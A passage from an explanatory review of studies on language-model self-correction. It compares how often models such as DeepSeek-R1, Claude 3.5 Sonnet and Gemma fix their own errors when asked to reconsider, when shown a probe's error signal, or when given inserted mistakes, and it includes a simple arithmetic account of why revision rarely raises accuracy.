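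The models revised wrong choices roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect errors, but their accuracy hardly changed. DeepSeek-R1's rose from 94.8% to 95.3%, and the other four models' fell by 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points. In ten repetitions of the experiment, reconsidering was no better than answering again from scratch for any model, and it was significantly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

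Simple arithmetic explains how these results fit together. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r_w and r_c the shares of wrong and right answers that the model revises, and f the share of revised wrong answers that become right. Revising a right answer always loses it if only one option is correct. The change in accuracy is therefore

(1 − a) × r_w × f − a × r_c

and it is positive only if (r_w / r_c) × f is greater than a / (1 − a). Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, revises 10% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones, and fixes a third of the wrong answers it revises. It gains about 7 answers and loses 16, even though it is five times as likely to revise a wrong answer. To break even, it would have to be twelve times as likely. The more accurate the model, the harder this becomes.

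Tao and colleagues then told the models which of their choices were wrong, without giving the right ones. Choosing at random among the other three explanations would fix a third of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, GPT-4o 33%, and the Mistral and Llama models only 17% each. A perfect error detector would have helped the Mistral and Llama models mainly by keeping them from changing correct choices to wrong ones.

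Reconsidering did more damage when the models estimated the star ratings of film reviews. Squared error rose by 5% to 29% for all five models. Some of this came from the prompt, because the increase was smaller when the researchers asked the models to revise only if they could identify a specific error. On a third test, with 250 problems about the order of events, the paper's statistics show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 53.0% to 54.8% (p = 0.002), which contradicts its statement that no model improved significantly over answering again.

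Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the right answer without new outside information. That would be true of a model that had already worked out everything the question implies, but real models haven't, so step-by-step reasoning can raise their accuracy without outside information.

In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma's accuracy improved from 75.5% to 79.2% because the model changed about half of its wrong answers and very few of its right ones. About a third of the changed wrong answers became right. Of the 856 wrong answers the model replaced, it had endorsed 328 as correct one step earlier. Neither stated confidence nor the strength of the verdict predicted which replacements would be right, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.53. The probe on the line break had an AUROC of 0.61, a weak signal but better than chance. Some of the improvement may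 come from length, since the second answers often included reasoning and the first ones could not. A fair comparison would let the model answer again at the same length without seeing its first attempt.

Correction can fail even when detection works well. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B at the equals sign of additions such as "327+471=". Most of their detectors predicted with more than 90% accuracy whether the first digit of the model's result would be right. Other probes recovered the first digit of the correct sum about as reliably, even when the model wrote a different digit. The researchers also applied a detector to 685 steps in the model's solutions to word problems. It flagged 200, of which 178 were wrong.

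After each flag, the program added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the sum. With the best wordings, the model corrected 21 of the 178 flagged errors (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. With a more forceful message, it corrected 9.0% and got one correct step wrong. The model's activations contained a good error signal, and an outside program reported it accurately, but the model could seldom use the report.

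Larger models can do much better when the error contradicts something in the prompt. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let models begin a solution, used another model to insert an error, and had the original model continue as if it had written the altered text. In one problem, the overtime rate was 1.2 times normal pay, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated with the wrong rate, then pointed out the conflict with the problem and corrected itself. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems that each model solved.

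| Model | Without an inserted error | With an inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B, a reasoning model | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model | 96.4% | 89.3% |

Inserted errors are probably easier to notice than a model's own, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge. A model can also check a wrong rate against the problem's text, but if it names the wrong capital city, the prompt contains nothing to check that against. Most of the evidence on self-reported errors comes from open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and models differ so much that results from small ones may be a poor guide to the best current systems. The newest commercial models in these experiments are GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, which Tao and colleagues tested only on MalAlgoQA. After the models reconsidered, accuracy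 fell from 96.8% to 96.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 84.2% to 83.1% for GPT-5.2.
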